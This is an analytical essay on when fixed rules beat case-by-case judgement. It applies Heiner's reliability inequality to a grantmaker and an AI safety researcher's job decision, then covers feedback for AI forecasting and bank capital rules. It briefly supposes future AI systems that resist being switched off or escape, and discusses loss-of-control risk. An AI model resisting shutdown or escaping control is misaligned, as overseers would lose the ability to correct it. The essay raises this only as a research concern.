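People who ignore such calculations do get better results if they are bad enough at telling real exceptions from false ones. To work out how bad, compare two policies over many decisions that the same rule covers. One person always keeps the rule. The other breaks it whenever the case in front of her looks like an exception. They act differently only when she thinks she sees one, so five quantities are enough:

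- p is the share of cases that are true exceptions
- s is the chance that she recognises a true exception
- f is the chance that she sees an exception in an ordinary case
- G is the average gain from breaking the rule when she is right
- L is the average loss from breaking it when she is wrong

Her judgement gains p × s × G per case and loses (1 − p) × f × L. She does better than the rule only if the gain is larger, which rearranges to

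s/f > ((1 − p)/p) × (L/G)

Suppose a foundation has a rule against funding research inside frontier AI companies. It receives 1,000 applications that the rule would exclude, and 20 of them deserve an exception. A good exception gains 10 and a bad one loses 5. A grant officer recognises 80% of the true exceptions (s) but also mistakes 10% of the ordinary applications for exceptions (f). Her s/f is 8, but to beat the rule she needs more than 24.5, which is the 49 ordinary applications per deserving one multiplied by the 0.5 ratio of loss to gain. She funds 16 of the 20 deserving applications, which gains 160, and 98 of the other 980, which loses 490. The foundation would have been better off by 330 if she had kept to the rule.

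If she saw false exceptions only 2% of the time, her ratio would be 40. She would make about 20 bad grants, losing 98, and come out 62 ahead.

False alarms matter much more here than missed exceptions. The first officer would gain 40 by learning to recognise every exception, but she would save 245 by halving her false alarms. Even if she recognised every exception, her judgement would beat the rule only if she were wrong about less than 4% of ordinary cases.

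Chappell warns that most people who think they have found a rare exception are mistaken. This is true of both officers, since only 14% of the first officer's exceptions are real, and 45% of the second's. But the second officer still beats the rule, because the gain from a good grant (G) is twice the loss from a bad one (L), so she only needs to be right more than a third of the time. Chappell's warning therefore can't justify a rule without some idea of G and L.

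Smart's sailor, who is certain of his calculation, has an f of zero and can beat any rule that has exceptions. If G and L are equal, someone less certain needs an s/f of 99 to beat a rule that is right 99% of the time. If her s is 80%, her f must be below 0.8%, which is hard to achieve for anyone who stands to gain from the exception.

### Heiner's reliability condition

In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner used the same inequality to explain why people behave predictably. People often misjudge their situation, so they do better with a small repertoire of actions they can use reliably. A good repertoire leaves out some actions that would help in rare conditions. Economists usually predicted behaviour by assuming that people choose the best available action, but Heiner pointed out that a perfectly informed optimiser would react to every small change and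 be very hard to predict.

Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, describes Heiner's test, under which an action belongs in the repertoire only if s/f, which Heiner calls the reliability ratio, exceeds a threshold he calls the tolerance limit. Breaking a rule is an action, so the test applies to it too.

*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) summarises Heiner's conclusion that when a problem is much too hard for the person facing it, simple rules usually work better than attempts to optimise. Heiner's inequality lets judgement beat a rule in more cases than this summary suggests. Someone who spots 50% of real exceptions and wrongly sees one in 40% of other cases has a ratio of 1.25, barely better than chance. But if 30% of cases are exceptions and a mistake loses a tenth of what a success gains, her judgement beats the rule at any ratio above about 0.23.

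The rule the researcher falls back on also matters. In one of Langlois's examples, a player earns 3 by matching another player's move and 0 by missing it, or can choose a generic action that earns 2 whatever the other player does. She should try to match only if she can do so more than two thirds of the time. If she can't, and the other player's three possible moves are equally likely, she should always choose the generic action, because repeating one specialised move would earn only 1 on average. "Never work for a frontier developer" is a specialised rule, which works well if most such companies would waste or misuse the researcher's work. "Take only jobs where I can publish my results" is closer to a generic one.

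In a later paper, *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1991), Langlois and Thomas Miceli found that uncertainty doesn't always favour rules. Suppose one of two situations occurs 95% of the time, and a person can identify the current one with 90% accuracy. She does better by always assuming the common one. If the two are equally common, that assumption is right only half the time, so she does better to use her own judgement. Heiner gets a different result by assuming that a more volatile environment also makes people worse at recognising what is happening. That is plausible, but Langlois and Miceli show that even then, someone could switch from judgement to a rule and back again as volatility increases.

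If nobody knows whether a rule is right in most cases, p may be close to one half. In that case, if gains and losses are equal, a person only has to do better than chance to beat the rule. Advocates of firm rules for AI sometimes overlook this. To justify a rule, they need evidence that exceptions are rare, or that people are very bad at spotting them.

### How strict to be about exceptions

The foundation could also tell its officer to make exceptions only when the evidence is overwhelming. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, describes the effect of this strictness. For example, a scowl may mean anger or just concentration, and someone who waits for a deeper scowl will raise fewer false alarms but miss more angry people. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, add the value of each outcome, so that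 people can also use the theory to decide how strict to be.

Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve among both ordinary applications and true exceptions, with the same spread but a higher average for the exceptions. The officer with an s of 80% and an f of 10% then does best by demanding much stronger evidence, so that she recognises only 33% of true exceptions and mistakes only 0.5% of ordinary applications for exceptions. Over 1,000 applications, she gains 66 and loses 25. Her ability to tell the two groups apart hasn't changed, but she now beats the rule by 41 instead of losing to it by 330.

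This is a good argument for a rule with a very high bar for exceptions, but it holds only if strong evidence can be trusted. A skilled applicant, or the officer's wishful thinking, can make an ordinary case look as good as the best real exception. If that happens in 1% of ordinary cases, the officer can't do better than the rule, however strict she is.

### Do enormous stakes justify exceptions?

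Someone who thinks that breaking a rule might help prevent human extinction will give G a huge value, which lowers the ratio she needs. But the result also depends on how L changes. The table uses the first officer's figures, with p at 2%, s at 80% and f at 10%.

| G | L | Required s/f | Result over 1,000 cases, compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24.5 | −330 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.245 | +15,510 |
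| 1,000 | 500 | 24.5 | −33,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 98 | −180,000 |

When only G rises, the argument from stakes works, but it does not justify relying on judgement, because someone who broke the rule every time, without looking at the case, would gain 15,100, almost as much as the officer. A required ratio below 1 means that the rule itself is bad.

When G and L both rise a hundredfold, the officer needs the same ratio as before, but her poor judgement does a hundred times more damage. AI strategy often resembles this row of the table, because actions that give people more influence over a dangerous technology usually also give them more chance to make things worse. Suppose the researcher's job would save 16,000 lives in expectation if it went well and lose 8,000 if it went badly. Counting trillions of future people makes both numbers much larger but leaves L/G at one half.

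L doesn't always rise with G. An engineer who has a rule against working at weekends should break it to report a flaw that could let a dangerous model escape, since she loses at most a weekend if she is wrong. The stakes favour an exception in cases like this, where the possible harm is small and easy to bound. The possible harm from theft, deception or a faster release is usually larger or harder to bound.

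G and L also have to be true averages. If the officer uses her own estimates for the cases she picked, the optimizer's curse will make G look too large.

### Rules and standards in law

Legal scholars have studied a related choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which a court interprets afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, points out that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts. If a rule takes 100 hours longer to write than a standard and saves four hours per case, it saves time overall if it covers more than 25 cases. The researcher may get only two or three such offers in her career, so the time saved can't justify her rule, though it might justify one for an organisation that advises thousands of people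 on AI careers.

Drivers can also check a speed limit more easily than they can predict a judge's opinion of their driving, so they are more likely to act as lawmakers intended. Similarly, an AI company can tell more easily whether it has passed a named test than whether it has taken reasonable care. But whoever writes the rule has to know which test to name, and a standard such as reasonable care lets them postpone that choice until they have learned more.

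Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail, a distinction he takes up again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can contain many exceptions and a standard can be crude, so it is unfair to compare a blunt rule with a careful judgement and conclude that rules in general are blunt. The foundation could write the exceptions it expects into the rule, such as grants for work that the company agrees to publish in full.

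A written exception still has to be easy to recognise. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who can recommend either one action for everyone or an action that depends on a condition, which the person taking the advice may misread. If she misreads a yes-or-no condition 10% of the time, the link between what she sees and the right action is only 80% as strong, and at 50% it disappears. An expert who worries about his reputation may still prefer the conditional advice, because when it fails, nobody can tell whether the advice was wrong or she misread the condition.

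In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats rules as entrenched generalisations, which people follow even in cases where the generalisation is false. Judith Wagner DeCew's review of the book gives two of his examples. The claim that driving above 55 miles an hour is dangerous is over-inclusive, because driving that fast is sometimes safe. A drinking age of 21 is under-inclusive, because some people over 21 can't drink responsibly either.

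The inequality deals only with over-inclusion, which p measures. The researcher's rule is probably under-inclusive too, since it would let her consult for a frontier developer or join a start-up that sells training data to one. Getting better at spotting exceptions would not help with that, because she would need to notice cases that the rule should cover but doesn't.

Schauer also sees rules as a way of allocating power, because whoever writes the rule keeps control over decisions that other people will make later. So the relevant s and f are those of the person who would decide without the rule. A foundation's director might trust herself to spot exceptions and still give her staff a firm rule, if they are less experienced or the applicants are their friends.

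### Deciding how to decide

A rule is only one way to guard against one's own mistakes. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) defines a second-order decision as the choice of a strategy for making later decisions. Besides rules, it lists presumptions, standards, delegating the decision, taking small steps, and picking an option without weighing reasons. Rules take effort beforehand and save it later, while delegation passes much of the effort to someone else.

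Some of these strategies can help an unreliable judge beat the rule. Suppose the first grant officer may make an exception only if a colleague with the same abilities agrees. If their errors are independent, the pair recognises 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of true exceptions and wrongly sees an exception in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of ordinary cases. The ratio of these rates is 64, far above the 24.5 needed to beat the rule, which neither officer could do alone. But colleagues tend to share assumptions. If the second officer endorses more than about a quarter of the first one's false exceptions, the pair does worse than the rule. The researcher would therefore learn more from someone sceptical of her reasoning than from a friend who reads the same things she does.

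Small steps help by reducing L. The officer's ratio of 8 is high enough if a mistake loses less than about 16% of what a success gains, instead of half. A trial grant would qualify if it kept 40% of the benefit (a gain of 4) and limited the loss to 0.6. A trial that shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion would not help.

She could also pay for an investigation. Langlois and Miceli reinterpret the generic action as an investigation that reveals the true situation for a fee. If the right choice is worth 100, the wrong one is worth nothing, and she is right 80% of the time unaided, she should pay up to 20 for a conclusive answer. Investigations of AI companies are seldom conclusive, so they would be worth less.

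All of this takes time, and so does considering each case. The second officer beat the rule by 62 over 1,000 cases, or 0.062 per case. If the time spent reading an application closely is worth more than that to the foundation, it should go back to the rule.

### What the researcher has to believe

Nobody has measured p, s or f for career choices in AI safety, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. The officer with a 10% false-alarm rate does worse than the rule if 2% of cases are exceptions and better if 6% are. A person's own record is weak evidence when it is short. Someone with an f of 10% would still judge ten ordinary cases without a false alarm 35% of the time.

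The researcher originally scored a good outcome from the job 46 points above staying at the university and a bad one 64 points below, so G is 46 and L is 64. Her enquiries went well, but a bad company could also have passed them by putting her in touch with its happiest former employees. Suppose a good company has a 70% chance of passing and a bad one 20%, so her ratio is 3.5. If she thinks her rule is wrong about one frontier company in ten, she needs a ratio of 12.5 and should refuse the job. A colleague who thinks the rule is wrong about three in ten needs a ratio of only 3.2 and would tell her to accept.

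They can't settle this by counting, because there are only a handful of such companies and people disagree about which are good. But she now knows that if one in ten is good, changing her mind would take a test that a good company would pass 70% of the time and a bad one less than 6% of the time. Praise from former employees is too easy to arrange. It might be enough if the company had delayed a release because its safety staff objected, even though the delay hurt it.

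## Does AI strategy give the feedback and stability that trustworthy rules of thumb need?

The researcher thinks she would learn more from a delayed release than from former employees' praise. But she has never found out how a company's safety staff fared after it delayed a release, so this is only a hunch. Experienced firefighters also rely on hunches, and others on the scene are usually wise to trust them.

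*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein mostly agreed about when to trust expert intuition. This surprised them, because Klein had spent much of his career studying expert intuition at its best, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often intuition fails. They agreed that the environment has to contain valid cues, meaning stable links between things a person can notice and what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

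Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than choosing between two as he had expected. They imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. They could do this because they had seen so many fires. Kahneman's formative experience was interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. He and Klein therefore warn against treating confidence as evidence of skill.

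A cue can be valid without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets are favourable. An investor trying to pick shares has a harder problem, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-term political forecasting may be just as hard, since Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

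In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors fell into both groups. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Experts tended to do better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they were judging didn't change.

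Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have this mixture of skills. An AI safety researcher may have excellent intuitions about why an experiment failed, since she can test them within days, but poor ones about whether a company's board will keep its promises, and she may feel equally sure of both. Choosing an employer is also much like selecting personnel, which is on Shanteau's second list.

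Simple formulas often do better than experts when the available cues predict outcomes only weakly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate in 63 of them and experts in eight, while the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days.

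Consistency can improve judgement even without feedback. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. The models almost always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. Goldberg built them without using the true diagnoses, which he needed only to check their accuracy. A funder could similarly work out how she usually weighs the features of an application and apply the same weights every time. This would remove some of the noise from her judgement, but the formula would keep her biases, such as giving too much weight to famous universities.

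### How feedback can mislead

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, the meteorologist's. Kahneman and Klein illustrate a wicked one with an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and seemed to be right.

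People who refuse to work for an AI company could have the same problem. Suppose they refuse because they expect the company to ignore its safety staff. The company then has fewer and less experienced safety staff, who are easier to ignore, so the prediction comes true partly because people acted on it.

A warning can prevent the accident that would have shown it was correct. If someone correctly reports ten dangerous flaws and the company fixes them all, no accident follows. Her record then looks the same as that of someone who reported ten flaws that didn't exist, unless somebody checks whether the reported flaws were real.

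Decision-makers also rarely see the results of options they rejected. Suppose a foundation funds 20 of 100 applications and 14 of the projects succeed. If 56 of the 80 rejected projects would also have succeeded, a lottery would have had the same 70% success rate on average. The staff may still think they are good at choosing, because they see only the projects they funded. The foundation could test this by funding a few rejected projects at random, but a researcher choosing a job can't try a random sample of the alternatives.

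Catastrophes are even harder to learn from. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 90%. If the annual risk is 0.1%, that chance is 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish between these two risks. By the usual 95% standard, they don't even rule out a risk of 25% a year. The record can never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

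Quick feedback can also mislead if people rely on how the work feels. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge even the direction of a tool's effect on their own work.

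Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later paper by Hogarth and his colleagues that distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the one where they use it. The environment is kind when the two match closely. AI safety researchers learn from systems that people can still switch off, and hope to apply the lessons to systems that might resist being switched off. Even perfect feedback from today's systems could mislead them about those later ones.

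### Five AI questions, sorted by their feedback

The table gives rough estimates for five questions that matter in AI strategy.

| Question | Delay before feedback | Past cases | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will benchmark scores rise? | Weeks to months | Dozens of benchmarks, hundreds of models | Scores keep rising, but the pace changes |
| How common will familiar incidents be, such as online fraud? | Months to a year | Many thousands | Low, because attackers and defenders adapt |
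| What will a policy achieve? | Years | A handful | Low |
| What will joining a developer achieve? | Years, if ever | Perhaps hundreds of people, with almost no scored outcomes | Low, because companies change |
| How likely are people to lose control of advanced AI? | None until it happens | No catastrophes, some minor incidents | Unknown |

Benchmark trends provide the best feedback. A forecaster can make dozens of predictions a year and score them all, although Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Her knowledge of AI's current ability also goes out of date quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A manager who learned last December which tasks to give to AI now needs to relearn this. A rule about the rate of growth may last longer than one about the current level.

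Incident rates also give regular feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that cybercrime losses recorded by the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Someone who forecasts the next figure will know within about a year how close the forecast was. But the total doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused, and skill at predicting these losses may not carry over to rarer events. The institute's experts had no comparable annual figures to learn from when they gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

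People can often see what policy a government adopted, but not what would have happened without it. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. People will eventually know whether such a restriction happened, but that won't show whether restrictions make anyone safer. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show them whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking how likely the event is under each choice. That would make forecasts more useful, but only the forecast for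 the choice people actually make can be scored.

The researcher has even less to learn from. Suppose she treats a company's past delay of a release as a sign that it is a good employer, and the sign is right 70% of the time. She would need about 40 cases with known outcomes to distinguish it reliably from a coin flip. If she worked one job at a time and each took two years to judge, this would take 80 years. She could learn faster from other people's careers, but somebody would have to establish whether each person's work had made AI safer or more dangerous, and people disagree about that even with hindsight.

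Nobody has a loss-of-control catastrophe to learn from. The closest figures in the institute's survey are for any AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08% and 2% if it is slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so choosing the experts with the best short-term records may not improve such estimates.

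### How good are forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters should do best on benchmarks, which give them so much feedback. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

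The table combines some of his results with two other sources. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of them with some experience in AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports on a panel that the institute surveys regularly. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The revenue figures are annualised.

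| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
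| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | AI experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecasts of task length were nearly out of date before the survey closed. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR published the new figure three days before it closed. The same panel's median forecasts for human-level AI, assuming it arrives this century, were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel's low task-length forecast for 2026 is only a weak reason to suspect that these dates are also too late, because the definition of human-level AI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, not just software.

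Some forecasts did not underestimate AI progress. The 421 respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and overestimated progress on a well-known coding benchmark. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Past mistakes can be a poor guide to future ones. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who scored her predictions for 2025 found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She felt that she had made the opposite mistakes in previous years, so correcting for them would have made her 2025 forecasts worse.

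### Does extending the trend beat expert judgement?

The best evidence for simple extrapolation comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat either of two rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

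However, the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices. Many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and the simple rules suit both. But AI improved on each of four tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong every time. Superforecasters had given the actual results on these tests an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

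The 2025 survey gives mixed evidence on extending trends as a rule of thumb. Respondents expected AI to score 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark where it reached 82%, and Epoch AI thinks this was partly because some of them didn't extend the existing trend. Many did extend the revenue trend and assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion.

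Anyone extending a trend has to decide how far back it goes. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 1.5 hours in April 2026, with 8.4 months left in the year, that rate gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

which happens to match the expert panel's forecast. But according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo had just shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast becomes 1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4), or about 6.4 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track. Both calculations are simple extrapolations, and one gives almost twice the other's answer. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last and often forecast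 something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Detailed models have the same difficulty. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that described month by month how AI might develop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its figures with what had happened. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75%. That is a good result for such a specific forecast, although they graded it themselves. The result also depends on which version of the model is compared with the data. Task length grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

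In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling had barely changed their forecasts and had made them somewhat more confident. In November, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

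The evidence is limited and doesn't show that extrapolation beats models or experts on AI. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so five correct forecasts are much weaker evidence than they would be if the scores were independent. Most of the forecasts also cover a single period in which progress sped up, so anyone who expected fast progress looks skilled, whether or not they were. Nobody appears to have fixed an extrapolation rule in advance and tested it against experts and detailed models on a large set of AI questions.

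### Which rules can people learn from experience?

People can learn useful rules for benchmark trends and common incidents if they record their forecasts and keep updating the rules. They may learn, for example, to extend the recent trend and to distrust forecasts only slightly above today's score. They can also learn about some parts of larger questions. Nobody gets prompt feedback on whether a company is making AI safer, but outsiders can check every few months whether it has published the safety reports it promised.

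People working in AI don't yet get enough feedback to learn trustworthy rules of thumb about the effects of policies, careers and efforts to prevent loss of control. Explicit calculation has the same problem, because the same people estimate the probabilities. So does the researcher's firm rule, since she had no more feedback when she wrote it than she has now.

She could borrow a rule from a setting where people have seen many outcomes. Auditors, for example, have long experience of what happens when the people checking a company depend on it for their income. From them she might take the rule of keeping enough savings to be able to resign. She would still have to judge how closely an AI company resembles an audit client, and she has no feedback on that either. She can be more confident in a rule that has worked in several different industries.

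If she takes the job, she can also arrange some early feedback. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. She might write that her manager ignored her objections, or that the company stopped her from publishing. She could find out within months whether either was happening.

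## What does bank regulation show about simple rules when the stakes are systemic?

Bank regulators have had much more feedback than the researcher. Between 2007 and 2009, dozens of the world's largest banks collapsed or needed a government rescue, and economists could later check which rules would have identified those banks in advance. Banks also resemble AI companies in ways that cities and flu cases don't. One failure can harm people far outside the company, and managers change what they do when regulators change the rules.

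The main rules concern a bank's capital, which is roughly the owners' money in it. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can survive larger losses. The leverage ratio compares capital with everything the bank owns:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

The risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets for less:

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (weight 1 × asset 1 + weight 2 × asset 2 + …)

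Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, set the weights at 100% for company loans, 50% for mortgages and 0% for the government bonds of most rich countries. It required a ratio of at least 8%. The table applies both ratios to two invented banks, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds (weight 0%) | 60 | 10 |
| Mortgages (weight 50%) | 30 | 20 |
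| Company loans (weight 100%) | 10 | 70 |
| Total assets | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 25 | 80 |
| Capital | 3 | 6 |
| Leverage ratio | 3% | 6% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 12% | 7.5% |

Bank A looks safer on the risk-weighted ratio and Bank B on the leverage ratio. If company loans lose a tenth of their value, B loses $7 billion and fails, while A still has $2 billion of capital. If mortgages lose a tenth instead, A loses all its capital and B still has $4 billion. The risk-weighted ratio is the better guide only if its weights reflect the losses that occur.

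In 2004, Basel II let large banks estimate risks with their own models. In the Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimated that a large bank's models could have up to several million parameters. Banks typically estimated market risks from less than five years of data and loan risks from 20 to 30 years, which is barely one cycle of boom and crisis. Markowitz's method also had too little data for the number of parameters, even though it had far fewer to estimate.

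### Which ratio picked out the failing banks?

Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failures, including banks that governments rescued. The failed banks' leverage ratios had averaged 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

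The result reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. In this group, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio alone did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to measure, or that American banks had responded to an existing leverage rule by buying riskier assets.

They also used the small banks to test a model with five indicators, including capital and liquidity (how much of a bank's assets it can quickly turn into cash). When the model was trained on 100 banks, a sample with only about five failures, it predicted worse than any of its indicators alone, and even worse than assuming the same failure rate for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than the constant rate but still worse than the liquidity indicator alone.

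In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) compared 11 indicators using data on 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed. For each indicator, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. A leverage ratio below 4.15% flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio gave a gap of about 22 points. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%. But Wachovia, an American bank, failed with a ratio of 5.6%, partly because of its risky mortgages.

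Even the leverage ratio would be a poor warning sign in normal times. Over a third of these banks failed, so just over half of those below the cut-off failed. If only 1% of banks were about to fail, about 98% of the warnings would be false.

The two studies overlap, since both used large banks' accounts from the end of 2006, and the earlier one drew on preliminary work by two co-authors of the later one. Banks still reported their ratios under Basel I at that time, so the "complex" ratio used only a few fixed weights. Neither study shows how well the banks' own models would have predicted failure.

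Aikman and colleagues simulated such models, with losses based on corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011. The model-based rule was supposed to leave a bank short of capital once in 1,000 years. With five years of data, it left the bank short about once in 100 years, because after a calm period the last crisis dropped out of the data and the capital requirement fell. Basel I's fixed weights never left the bank short on its whole portfolio, but they required about 50% more capital. A different set of fixed weights, based on credit ratings, did better than the model even when scaled to require the same average capital.

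The model did better on the riskiest loans. Losses exceeded capital in about 6% of years under the model and 30% under Basel I, although the model required two to three times as much capital. On the whole portfolio, the model met its target with about 20 years of data. Adding a simple floor to the model also helped. If the bank could never assume a default rate below half the historical average, it then ran short only on the riskiest loans, and it generally needed less capital than under the fixed weights.

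### How banks game each rule

These simulations assume that banks don't respond to the rules. But a leverage rule requires the same capital for $100 of government bonds as for $100 of risky corporate bonds, so a bank can earn more on the same capital by buying the risky ones.

Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that American banks shifted toward riskier securities under a new leverage rule. They compared 15 banks subject to the rule with the 18 next largest. After regulators settled the details in 2014, the average yield on the first group's securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the second group's, and the banks seem to have bought riskier securities rather than just selling safe ones. Their overall risk didn't rise, probably because those closest to the limit also raised more capital. Grill and Lang found that EU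 banks also take slightly more risk under a leverage rule, but that the extra capital more than makes up for it.

Banks game a complex rule by manipulating its inputs. Under Basel I, a $100 company loan requires $8 of capital. If a bank's own model halves the loan's risk weight, the requirement falls to $4, but the loan is just as risky. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) studied German banks as they adopted their own models from 2007. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the model-based system had lower risk weights but higher losses, and banks charged more interest on them.

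In a summary for the Cato Institute, the same economists report that even for loans to the same firm in the same year, banks using models reported a lower chance of default and charged a higher interest rate. This strongly suggests that the banks knew about the risk, and that the crisis wasn't the only reason their models looked too optimistic.

Gaming may also affect which measure predicts best. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failures better than the leverage ratio in North America, where regulators had already limited leverage, and worse elsewhere. This fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once it becomes a target, although regional differences in risk could also explain the result.

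### A simple rule as a backstop

After the crisis, regulators agreed on Basel III in 2010, which kept risk weights as the main rule and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. A bank has to satisfy whichever rule requires more capital.

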